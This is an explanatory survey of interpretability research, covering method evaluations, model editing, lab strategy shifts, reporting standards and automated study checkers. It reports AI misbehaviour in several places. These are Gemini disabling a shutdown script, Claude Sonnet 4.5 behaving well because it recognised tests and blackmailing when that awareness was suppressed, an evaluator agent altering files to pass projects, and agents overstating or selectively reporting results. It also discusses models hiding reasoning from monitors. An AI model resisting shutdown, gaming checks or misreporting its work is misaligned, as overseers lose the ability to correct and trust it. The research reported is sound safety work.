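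Casper gives the example of a neuron that seems to detect dogs. A feature visualisation may suggest this interpretation, and photographs of dogs that activate the neuron may support it, but the neuron could still be doing something more complicated that merely correlates with dogs. Casper wanted researchers to use the interpretation, for example by removing the neuron and testing what changes. To see how often they did, Casper looked up the papers accepted in 2021 by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, with "interpretability" in their titles. There were four, and none connected its evaluation to anything of practical value.

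Casper and colleagues also ran a practical test of nine methods that generate images to show what a network responds to. The test used 12 *trojans*, which are hidden triggers that make an image classifier give a wrong answer. People studied the images and tried to identify the triggers in multiple-choice questions. A trigger can be a pattern that appears in no dataset, so nobody could find it by studying the classifier's ordinary mistakes. Three of the four feature visualisation methods did poorly. Even the better methods led people to the right answer less than half the time on average, though combining all nine worked best.

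Chris Potts's essay *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* argues that the field has already had practical benefits. In 2013 Zeiler and Fergus used a new way of explaining a network's decisions to find a better ImageNet classifier. The discovery of induction heads led to better state space models, an alternative to transformers. These examples show that interpretability can help developers build more capable models, but unlike Casper's test, they don't show which tool someone should use to find a fault.

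### Locating a fact and changing it

ROME, a method that rewrites one fact by altering the weights of one MLP, was based on the assumption that researchers who know where a model stores a fact also know where to change it. Its developers chose which layer to edit with *causal tracing*, a form of activation patching. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether tracing predicts where an edit will succeed.

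In one of their examples, a model completes a sentence about the city where the Space Needle stands, and gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. Adding random noise to the encoding of "Space Needle" lowers the probability to 0.001. The researcher then restores the original activations in a few neighbouring layers, leaves the noise in place, and measures

tracing effect = [p(restored) − p(noised)] / [p(original) − p(noised)]

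For example, if restoring the activations raised the probability to 0.462, the effect would be 0.5, and those layers would appear to carry much of the information about Seattle.

Hase and colleagues traced 652 facts that GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion weights, could complete correctly. They then used ROME to replace each fact with a false one, editing a different layer each time, and measured

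edit success = [p(false answer after) − p(false answer before)] / [1 − p(false answer before)]

At layer 6, where ROME normally makes its edits, edits were slightly less successful when the tracing effect was larger (a correlation of −0.13). At most other layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

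These correlations may be low partly because ROME worked almost everywhere. Its average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer Hase and colleagues tested except the last, which left little variation to predict from tracing. But they also found low correlations with other editing methods, measures of success, models and datasets. ROME also works well in the early and middle layers, although tracing placed many facts elsewhere.

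One reply is that finding where activations carry information about the right answer, as tracing does, is a different question from finding which weights can produce a new answer. Since every layer adds its output to the residual stream, an edited layer may be able to add a strong signal for "Paris" even if the model normally retrieves "Seattle" in another layer. Hase and colleagues still consider tracing a reasonable way to locate information. They also tried a version of editing closer to tracing, in which the edit has to restore the right answer despite the noise used in tracing. Tracing did help predict success on this version, but always editing an early or middle layer would still have worked better than using tracing to choose the layer.

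This result also weakens the common argument that researchers have located a concept if editing the model there produces the expected change, because editing elsewhere might have worked too. A method can therefore be useful even if the explanation that inspired it is wrong, and a correct explanation may not help with a particular task.

### Google DeepMind's proxy tasks

In December 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had stopped pursuing complete reverse engineering. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) wrote that they were disappointed by the field's progress towards this goal, and that most techniques struggled with large models that write long chains of reasoning and act as agents. They argued that most additional researchers would achieve more by working on practical problems, but did not call for others to abandon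 complete reverse engineering.

The team chooses a goal that matters for the safety of future AI, then finds a *proxy task*, a measurable task on current models that should indicate progress towards that goal. For example, researchers who want to uncover hidden goals in future systems can practise on models with planted ones. The team asks whether success on the task would make them think they were closer to the goal. They regret spending much of 2024 improving the reconstruction scores of sparse autoencoders, a task that did not pass this test.

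They also recommend trying the simplest methods first, including methods that don't look inside the model. In one investigation, Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems on a computer and learned that it would be shut down before it could finish. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when instructed to allow the shutdown. The team read its written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about whether to finish the problems or allow the shutdown. When they changed the prompt to say that shutdown took priority, it always complied. They investigated no further because this had confirmed the explanation.

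A proxy task can also test an explanation of a model's internals. In a project the team supervised, researchers compared a model trained to reason step by step with its base model. The two differed most at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model reconsidered its approach. The researchers guessed that the base model could already reconsider but didn't do so at the right times. To test this, they had the base model write the answers and used the reasoning model only to determine when it should go back. This hybrid recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance.

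The team acknowledges that researchers can get better at a proxy task without getting closer to the real goal. A lie detector that responds only to phrases such as "I should lie now" could score perfectly on a test but miss a model that deceives more carefully. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review of the new strategy, endorses it but identifies this as its main risk. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* is more critical and argues that researchers have to commit either to understanding the model or to improving scores on proxy tasks.

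### Steering Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release

The DeepMind team's leading example is an audit Anthropic carried out in 2025, before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model misbehaved in 0% of Anthropic's existing alignment tests, an unexpected improvement. But it had also become much better at recognising tests, which might have been the only reason it behaved well.

Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic looked for a direction in the model's activations that represented its awareness of being tested. They derived a steering vector by comparing activations on a pair of contrasting prompts, then subtracted it while the model took the tests. The rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8%. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, this simple vector worked better than sparse autoencoders, and the researchers didn't need a detailed account of how the model recognises a test.

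The experiment is good evidence that the score of 0% was unreliable, but it is less clear what the 8% measures. Subtracting a vector can have side effects, and the DeepMind team sees a core difficulty in showing that a change in behaviour comes from reduced awareness of the test. Several other vectors stopped Sonnet 4.5 from mentioning that it was being tested but did not make it blackmail anyone when a test gave it the opportunity. Those vectors may have removed only the remarks, not the awareness, or the vectors that did lead to blackmail may have also changed something else. Subtracting unrelated vectors of the same size is one way to check for general damage, but it would not rule out every side effect.

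The steering also removed only some of the model's awareness, so 8% is not a reliable estimate of how often the model would misbehave if it had no suspicion. The vector has to pass a separate test of whether it reduces awareness before the rate of misbehaviour can serve as a result, because choosing the vector that caused the most misbehaviour would have assumed the answer.

Lindsey's team began this work without a proxy task. They wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards believing it was in real use, and found that it blackmailed more often. The DeepMind team reports that Lindsey finds objective tasks useful for checking a result at the end of a project but not very helpful during the research.

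### The case for full understanding

*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, an essay from the same month by a member of OpenAI's interpretability team, defends the goal of fully understanding neural networks. It compares practical methods to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, which gives the programmer a little information with each printout and may mislead them. A debugger, which lets the programmer inspect the program as it runs, can reveal several false assumptions at once. Similarly, an account of a model's mechanisms would be most valuable when the model's behaviour fits more than one hypothesis, for example when a scheming model behaves just like an honest one.

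The essay also argues that future AI systems will probably be very different from current ones. Unless researchers know why a fix works, they can't tell which changes in the next model would break it. ROME illustrates the concern, since its edits succeed for reasons other than the one its developers used to choose which layer to edit.

Someone who accepts these arguments still needs a way to measure progress before the understanding is complete. The essay proposes two tests.

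- *Feature quality.* Researchers replace each feature's activations with ones predicted from its explanation, as Tigges and colleagues later did for neurons. The model should perform as well as before.
- *Circuit faithfulness.* Researchers apply causal scrubbing, or a stricter successor, to the circuit. Again, performance should not fall.

Every technique currently scores zero on the strongest forms of such tests, so researchers have to use weaker versions and make them stricter as methods improve. This creates an incentive problem, because a paper that meets a stricter standard may describe a circuit that looks no more impressive than earlier ones. The essay argues that the field should give more credit for rigour.

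As evidence of progress, it compares the indirect-object circuit with circuits the OpenAI team found in new models trained to be easier to interpret. The older circuit has 26 attention heads with 64 channels each, or 1,664 channels, and leaves out the MLPs. The new circuits explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. They also pass a slightly harder test, because the OpenAI team replaced ablated activations with their averages over all the training text instead of over sentences for one task, so the circuits had to supply more of the information themselves.

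This is a large improvement, but GPT-2 was not trained to have simple circuits. According to the essay, this makes the comparison harder, and neurons chosen at random from the new models are much less clear than those in the selected circuits. The stated next goal is a fully interpretable version of GPT-1, a language model from 2018.

Cammarata's October 2026 essay also supports the ambitious side. When he and his colleagues first studied InceptionV1, they could interpret almost none of the neurons in its last layer. He then retrained it with ordinary improvements to its architecture and found 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. He calls it the first non-trivial network he feels he mostly understands, but he did not measure this understanding with either of the two tests above.

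A commenter on *An Ambitious Vision* doubted that full understanding is possible, because no person could hold all the detail of a large model in mind. Even answering one question with certainty would require showing that no hidden structure elsewhere in the model changes the answer. The commenter asked why the aim shouldn't be called pragmatic if it is only to give more reliable answers than simpler methods.

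Another commenter defended the ambitious approach by arguing that practical methods have a limit. If developers use a signal of bad behaviour to train that behaviour away, the model may learn to hide the signal. An explanation of what caused the behaviour might let them correct it directly, and might be harder for the model to evade. The commenter thought the disagreement was mainly about whether ambitious research could succeed in time.

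One critic of the DeepMind post argued that demanding foreseeable benefits discourages fundamental science, since Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how people would use their theories. Another replied that the vast majority of the world's progress comes from incremental work.

The two sides agree on more than their titles suggest. The DeepMind team accepts falsifiable predictions about a model's internals as proxy tasks, and the OpenAI essay calls for measuring progress. But the DeepMind team would judge reverse engineering by its results on practical tasks, while by the essay's standard a more rigorous explanation of a small model would be progress even if nobody can use it yet. Researchers can already use proxy tasks to compare methods, which they can't do with a test on which every method scores zero. If the essay is right about future systems, however, the methods that do best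 in these comparisons today could be the ones that stop working.

### Anthropic's priorities in December 2026

Anthropic's interpretability team has also moved towards practical work. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* on December 3 that the team had historically aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable parts, but over the past year had turned to research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team now concentrates on detecting misbehaviour that a model doesn't reveal in words and on finding the causes of unwanted behaviour, while continuing some basic research on how models think and generalise.

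One reason for the change is that methods based on reading a model's outputs may be getting weaker. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The DeepMind team could explain Gemini's resistance to shutdown because Gemini had written out the relevant reasoning. If future models do more of this reasoning without writing it out, investigators may need to read activations even to answer questions that now seem easy.

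The other reason is that AI systems have caused real incidents, including attacks on other people's computers and attempts to hide forbidden actions. Anthropic's investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, which Lindsey sees as a natural question for interpretability. But researchers can't check their explanation of a real incident against a known answer, as they can with a planted behaviour.

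### The AIMO Interpretability Challenge

*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) announces a competition with an answer key, in which entrants predict whether a model that has solved a difficult maths problem will still succeed when the problem changes. Someone choosing between two models with the same test score would want to know this, because one of them may rely on a shortcut that fails when the numbers change. The models come from the AI Mathematical Olympiad (AIMO), a contest for AI systems that attracted more than 4,000 teams in 2026.

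The organisers collected 180 competition problems, half of which had never appeared on the internet. Mathematicians turned each problem into a template, with a program that calculates the answer when the numbers change. One template concerns a triangle ABC with a circle through A, B and a point on AC. The solver must find the length of a segment BE as a fraction m/n in lowest terms and give m + n. With BC = 7, CA = 8 and AB = 3, BE is 441/335 and the answer is 776.

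For each problem, the organisers run a model on many variants. If the model gets the original right but fails on most of the variants, they label it fragile on that problem. Otherwise, they label it robust. They leave out cases that aren't clear-cut. An entrant's program receives the problem, the model and the kind of change, and predicts the label. Its score is the percentage of correct predictions.

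| | Problems | Approximate number of cases, with eight models |
|---|---|---|
| Public training set | 150 | 1,200 |
| Hidden test set | 30 | 240 |

Entrants never see the test problems. Their programs run on the organisers' computers without internet access and have an hour per problem on a machine with eight graphics processors. A separate track covers models with fewer than 10 billion weights, so that teams can use methods that take a lot of computation to train, such as sparse autoencoders.

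Before the competition opened, Štefánik and colleagues tested two simple methods on one model with 8 billion weights. A probe on the activations at the last token of the problem was right in up to 58.37% of cases (±7.5), compared with 50% for guessing. That lead is small given the uncertainty, especially as the organisers used the best-performing layer. A classifier that used signs of the model's confidence while it reasoned was more promising, at 69.23% (±10.13), but still leaves plenty of room for improvement.

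Small differences between entries will be hard to interpret. Even if the 240 test cases were independent, a score of 69% would have a standard error of about 3 percentage points. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because the cases come from only 30 problems. The organisers plan to report confidence intervals and test whether differences between entries are significant.

The answer key may also contain mistakes. The program for the triangle problem looks only for fractions with a denominator below 1,000. A triangle with BC = 8, CA = 9 and AB = 3 meets the template's stated conditions, but BE is then 2560/1859, so the program would return a wrong answer. Unless the organisers remove such cases, a model that solved this variant correctly would be marked wrong. Anyone can check the geometry and correct the program, though.

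This competition is closer to the common task method than MIB is, because the answers come from what the models do. It also tests prediction, which is part of Sharkey and colleagues' definition of understanding, but an entrant can predict the behaviour without knowing the mechanisms. The public data cover all the types of model in the hidden test, so an entrant could learn which models are usually fragile and guess accordingly. An entrant could also write new variants of a problem, run the model on them and see whether its reasoning stays consistent. Even the confidence classifier shows only that the model is unsure. That might help a user, but it doesn't explain how the model solved the problem.

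The organisers explicitly assume that a model's behaviour on the original problem will usually not be enough to predict the label. They will report results separately for each model and each kind of change, which should reveal entries that succeed mainly by recognising fragile models. A winning team could give better evidence of understanding by identifying the shortcut a model uses, predicting which new numbers will make the model fail, and showing that suppressing the shortcut changes its answers. The competition asks every team for a short technical report but scores only the accuracy of the predictions.

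## Reviews of the published literature and proposed reporting rules

Several reviewers have compared what interpretability papers claim with what their experiments can support. To do so, they distinguish between showing that an intervention had an effect and showing why that effect identifies a particular mechanism. A replication attempt from September 2026 illustrates the difference.

### An effect without its mechanism

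In their 2025 study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues also had the model continue a poem that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and it ended the second line with "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Suppressing them and switching on a "green" feature changed the last word, but only when the researchers intervened at the line break. They took this as evidence that the model picks a rhyme in advance and writes towards it.

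In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) tried similar interventions on four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion weights, in seven combinations of model, feature dictionary and rhyme. In all seven, the intervention worked at only one position, as it had in Claude, but that position was the last token before the rhyme or, in one case, the token before that. An intervention so close to the rhyme can push the next word towards the injected one even if the model has no plan. Random features also tended to have their largest effect there, though it was much smaller. The intervention's effect was large enough to change the text in only two of the seven combinations.

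Jacopin then intervened at the line break and let the models write the whole line. In one set, 703 of 720 lines began with the injected word, but the rhyme did not change. Replacing all the activations at the line break with those from a poem that rhymed differently changed the rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement.

A sharp effect at one position could therefore come from either planning or improvisation. Jacopin does not consider the Claude result refuted, because the open models are far smaller and the feature search could have missed features that represent a plan. The last test doesn't depend on that search, so it is the best evidence that these small models don't store the rhyme at the line break.

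### An audit of 10 papers, then 30

A faithfulness score or a successful ablation validates an explanation, but it identifies the mechanism only under further assumptions. Lin and Liu summarise this as "validation is not identification". For activation patching, one of these assumptions is that the patch doesn't work through a normally dormant pathway. Makelov and colleagues found that it can.

In May 2026 Lin and Liu reported an audit of ten papers on circuits, sparse autoencoders, causal abstraction and probing. One person coded each paper on four questions.

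| Question | Results |
|---|---|
| Does the abstract make a causal claim and say what supports it? | 2 made an explicit claim without naming its basis, and 8 implied one |
| Does the main text state the assumptions behind the claim? | None in a dedicated section, 6 partly, 4 not at all |
| Does the paper include a test that could refute the claim? | None fully, 3 partly, 7 not at all |
| Does it treat a validation score as enough to support the claim? | 5 yes, 3 partly, 2 no |

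The two papers that distinguished validation from identification were both written to expose flaws in validation methods. Lin and Liu chose the sample by hand, so they don't use it to estimate how common these practices are. Some of their coding is also debatable. They recorded no test that could refute the claim in the paper on indirect object identification, although Wang and colleagues had reported that their circuit failed the most demanding completeness test.

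For a larger audit, two people independently coded 30 papers. Lin and Liu measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It was 0.56 for the type of claim, 0.52 for tests that could refute the claim and 0.43 for the use of validation scores. The coders agreed on whether a paper stated its assumptions in 57% of cases, but chance alone would produce about 42% agreement, so kappa was only 0.26.

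Neither coder found a dedicated section on assumptions in any of the 30 papers. Lin and Liu treat this as their most robust result, but the coders had only each paper's title, abstract, research area, venue and year, so they could hardly have found such a section in the main text. The larger audit therefore adds little to the smaller one on this point.

Lin and Liu counted either 19 or 26 papers that relied on a validation score, depending on how they resolved disagreements. The stricter count included all six papers on sparse autoencoders but only two of the seven on activation patching. They suggest that published warnings about misleading patches have made researchers who use activation patching more careful.

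### 186 claims on Pearl's ladder

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues examined the wording of individual claims in a pilot study for *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, published in February 2026. They used the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of three kinds of causal question, which they illustrated with a model that refuses harmful requests.

1. *Association.* Do certain activations predict whether the model refuses? A probe can answer this.
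2. *Intervention.* Does changing those activations change how often it refuses? Patching or steering can answer this.
3. *Counterfactual.* The model complied with one particular harmful request. Would it have refused if the activations had been different?

Evidence from one rung does not justify a claim on a higher one. The pilot therefore gave each claim two ratings, one for the method and one for the wording, and calculated

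gap = max(0, rung of the wording − rung of the method)

Words such as "predicts" belong to the first rung, "mediates" to the second, and "encodes" or "the circuit" to the third. A researcher who trains a probe and concludes that the model "encodes" refusal has first-rung evidence for a third-rung claim, which is a gap of two.

Claude Opus 4.5 extracted 186 claims from 50 papers and rated them. Seven language models, including Opus 4.5, then rated the same claims separately. People defined the rungs, reviewed the worked examples given to the models, and arranged checks of 43 claims against the original papers. Of these, 84% needed no correction, and most errors were about where in the paper a claim appeared.

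One claim had no rating for its method. Of the other 185, 53.5% had a gap, including 12.4% with a gap of two. Twelve of these claims had a gap only because they used conventional phrases such as "the circuit", and counting them as having no gap lowers the figure to 47.0%. Gaps were equally common outside the abstracts, so a lack of space in abstracts doesn't explain them.

Joshi and colleagues give 47–54% as the robust range, but results from the seven models varied much more than that. The share of claims rated as having a gap was 34.4% with DeepSeek V3 and 65.6% with Mistral Large. Opus 4.5's second run, which used a fixed prompt, gave 41.9%. The study is also inconsistent about "encodes". Its instructions for rating claims put the word on the highest rung, but its checklist for researchers puts it on the lowest, where a probe would be enough to justify it.

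The pilot is therefore better evidence that readers could overinterpret many claims than that the claims are wrong. Joshi and colleagues warn against citing the figure as evidence that the field's findings are untrustworthy. The language in one of their worked examples went beyond its method, but several groups had replicated the findings.

### Disclosing the assumptions

Lin and Liu want conferences to add five requirements to their submission checklists. Researchers would

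- say in the abstract whether they are claiming a cause or only an association
- name the strategy that supports any causal claim
- list its assumptions in a numbered section, with reasons to believe them
- for each main assumption, test it, analyse what happens if it is false, or say what finding would count against it
- discuss how the conclusions would change if the assumptions failed.

For the indirect-object circuit, the list would include the assumptions that the circuit contains every pathway for the task, that patching doesn't activate other pathways, and that the logit difference captures the behaviour. In their checklist, Joshi and colleagues also ask which models and inputs the claim covers. This would help with a problem Lee and colleagues describe, in which a "refusal" feature found in chat conversations failed to carry over to ordinary web text.

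Lin and Liu borrow the idea from econometrics, where researchers who claim a causal effect are expected to explain early in the paper what allows them to infer it. For example, they may have to assume that treated and untreated people are comparable after accounting for certain measured differences. Economists still argue about such assumptions, but critics can see which one to dispute.

Medicine offers a closer comparison, because health researchers use mediation analysis, the method on which the formula for patching effects is based. They use it to study whether one thing affects another through an intermediate step, such as whether personality affects mental health through sleep. *A Systematic Review of the Reporting Quality of Observational Studies* (Rizzo, Cashin and colleagues, 2022) examined 50 such studies from 2017 to 2019. Only five stated assumptions needed for a causal conclusion,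 so interpretability researchers are evidently not unusual in leaving assumptions unstated. Seven described an analysis of how sensitive the results were to those assumptions. In 32 studies, the researchers measured the intermediate step and the outcome at the same time, which makes it hard to know which came first.

Health researchers responded with a reporting guideline, AGReMA. *Development of A Guideline for Reporting Mediation Analyses (AGReMA)* describes a plan to review published studies, run a Delphi process (repeated rounds of questions to experts), and hold a meeting to agree on the most important items. According to *A systematic review of mediation analysis frameworks*, the guideline's items include a diagram of the causal model that researchers are assuming. Rizzo and colleagues deliberately chose studies from before the guideline, so their figures provide a baseline but don't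 show whether the guideline helped. *Practical challenges in mediation analysis* still describes the reporting of mediation studies as often lacking.

### Reviewing papers after publication

A disclosed assumption is useful only if someone later checks it, but researchers have little incentive to publish a small replication or a failed experiment. Lan and colleagues cite a researcher who retested the indirect-object circuit with causal scrubbing and recovered only fractions of the original logit difference. The result appeared in a comment on an online forum, where readers of the original paper could easily miss it.

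One proposal is a public platform where researchers could post replications, negative results and partial experiments, and comment on a paper at any time. Contributors would build up a public record of their reviews. The platform would also record which claims depend on which others, and warn people following a claim if someone refuted an assumption it relies on. Such a platform could have brought together the rival accounts of group operations and the later work that reconciled them.

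Useful checks would gradually become guidelines. Precedents include MIAME, a 2001 standard for what biologists must report about experiments that measure gene activity, and GRADE, a system for rating the certainty of medical evidence.

Lan and colleagues illustrate an audit with an invented study of a model that flags possible heart attacks. The auditors reproduce the main patching results, but the study measures success only by the probability of the word "urgent". When they compare the logits for "urgent" and "non-urgent", several supposedly important parts of the model have no effect or the opposite effect, which a replication using only the original measure would have missed. The two measures can give different results because the labels also compete with other words. For example, if a patch raises the probability of each label from 0.2 to 0.3, "urgent" becomes more likely, but the difference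 between the two labels' logits stays at zero.

The platform had no users when Lan and colleagues proposed it, so nobody knows whether researchers would contribute enough to make it useful.

### Checking experiments automatically

Replication takes time, and AI agents can now produce interpretability studies faster than people can review them. *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) presents MechEvalAgent, an AI system that reads a study's report, inspects and runs its code, and answers a checklist of yes-or-no questions. It checks whether the conclusions follow from the results, whether another agent can reproduce the results, and whether the findings extend to new models or data.

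They tested the system on 30 projects, 20 by AI agents and 10 by people. It agreed with human judges on more than 80% of checks, found 67 of the 87 failures the judges had identified, and reported another 51. When it couldn't run the code, average agreement fell to about 45%. The judges took an average of 2.2 hours per project, while the system usually took less than half an hour for the agents' projects and about an hour for the human ones.

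Some of the failures were serious. One agent that tried to replicate the indirect-object study wrote that the evidence "strongly supports" the hypothesis, although the circuit retained −4.2% of the model's performance. Another agent reported a correlation of 0.66 without mentioning that it had used only the first 20 examples, and MechEvalAgent got 0.72 on the full dataset. One of the human projects lacked the code for two reported sets of experiments.

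The accuracy of MechEvalAgent is less certain than these examples suggest. Three of the researchers who built it rated its reports, with only one rater per project. Their average ratings were above 4.7 out of 5, which suggests that most of the 51 extra failures were real, but no independent reviewer confirmed this. In early runs, the system sometimes altered a project's files to justify a pass, and preventing this required stricter instructions and restricted file access. Chenhao Tan, one of the developers, had acknowledged in a 2025 talk, *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, that they did not know how to evaluate such an evaluator.

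Rerunning the code can expose a missing experiment or a wrong number, but it can't show that the experiment identifies a mechanism. An agent that reran Jacopin's first test would find the same peak just before the rhyme. To learn whether the model had planned the rhyme, the agent would also have to think of intervening earlier and letting the model write the whole line. MechEvalAgent looks for new tests when it checks whether a finding generalises, but it was less reliable there. It sometimes checked only whether early layers had a similar role in another model, which the human judges considered too weak. Tan notes that human reviewers also disagree about what it means for a finding to generalise.

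### Objections to common rules

A completed checklist can make a weak study look rigorous. Lin and Liu expect that some researchers would write empty statements of their assumptions, and want reviewers to look for real tests instead of accepting any section with the right heading. Lan and colleagues say that guidelines should set minimum requirements and be only one part of a judgement about a study. Bai and colleagues say that passing automated checks does not guarantee quality, although failing them reveals specific problems. They also found that yes-or-no questions work badly when the evidence is mixed.

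Lan and colleagues address the objection that the field is too young, or changes too quickly, for common standards. They argue that early drafts would reveal where researchers disagree, and that the community could revise them as methods improve. They expect general methods such as activation patching to last even if particular tools do not. Lin and Liu's rule lets researchers choose any method but requires them to state its assumptions.

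Researchers with practical aims might say that a method needs no causal theory if it works. Lin and Liu would exempt papers that make no causal claims. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a proxy task supports a broader conclusion only if it rules out explanations under which the method would succeed on the proxy but fail at the real goal. They cite the autoencoder probes that did worse when the data changed. Testing on the new data would reveal the same failure without stated assumptions, but researchers would need to know which change to test.

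Enforcing a disclosure rule would also be harder than writing one. Lin and Liu's two coders often disagreed about whether an abstract partly stated its assumptions, and conference reviewers could face the same difficulty. Lin and Liu argue that this is a reason to require a numbered list of assumptions. Reviewers could then easily see whether researchers had stated any, but would still have to decide whether an important one was missing.
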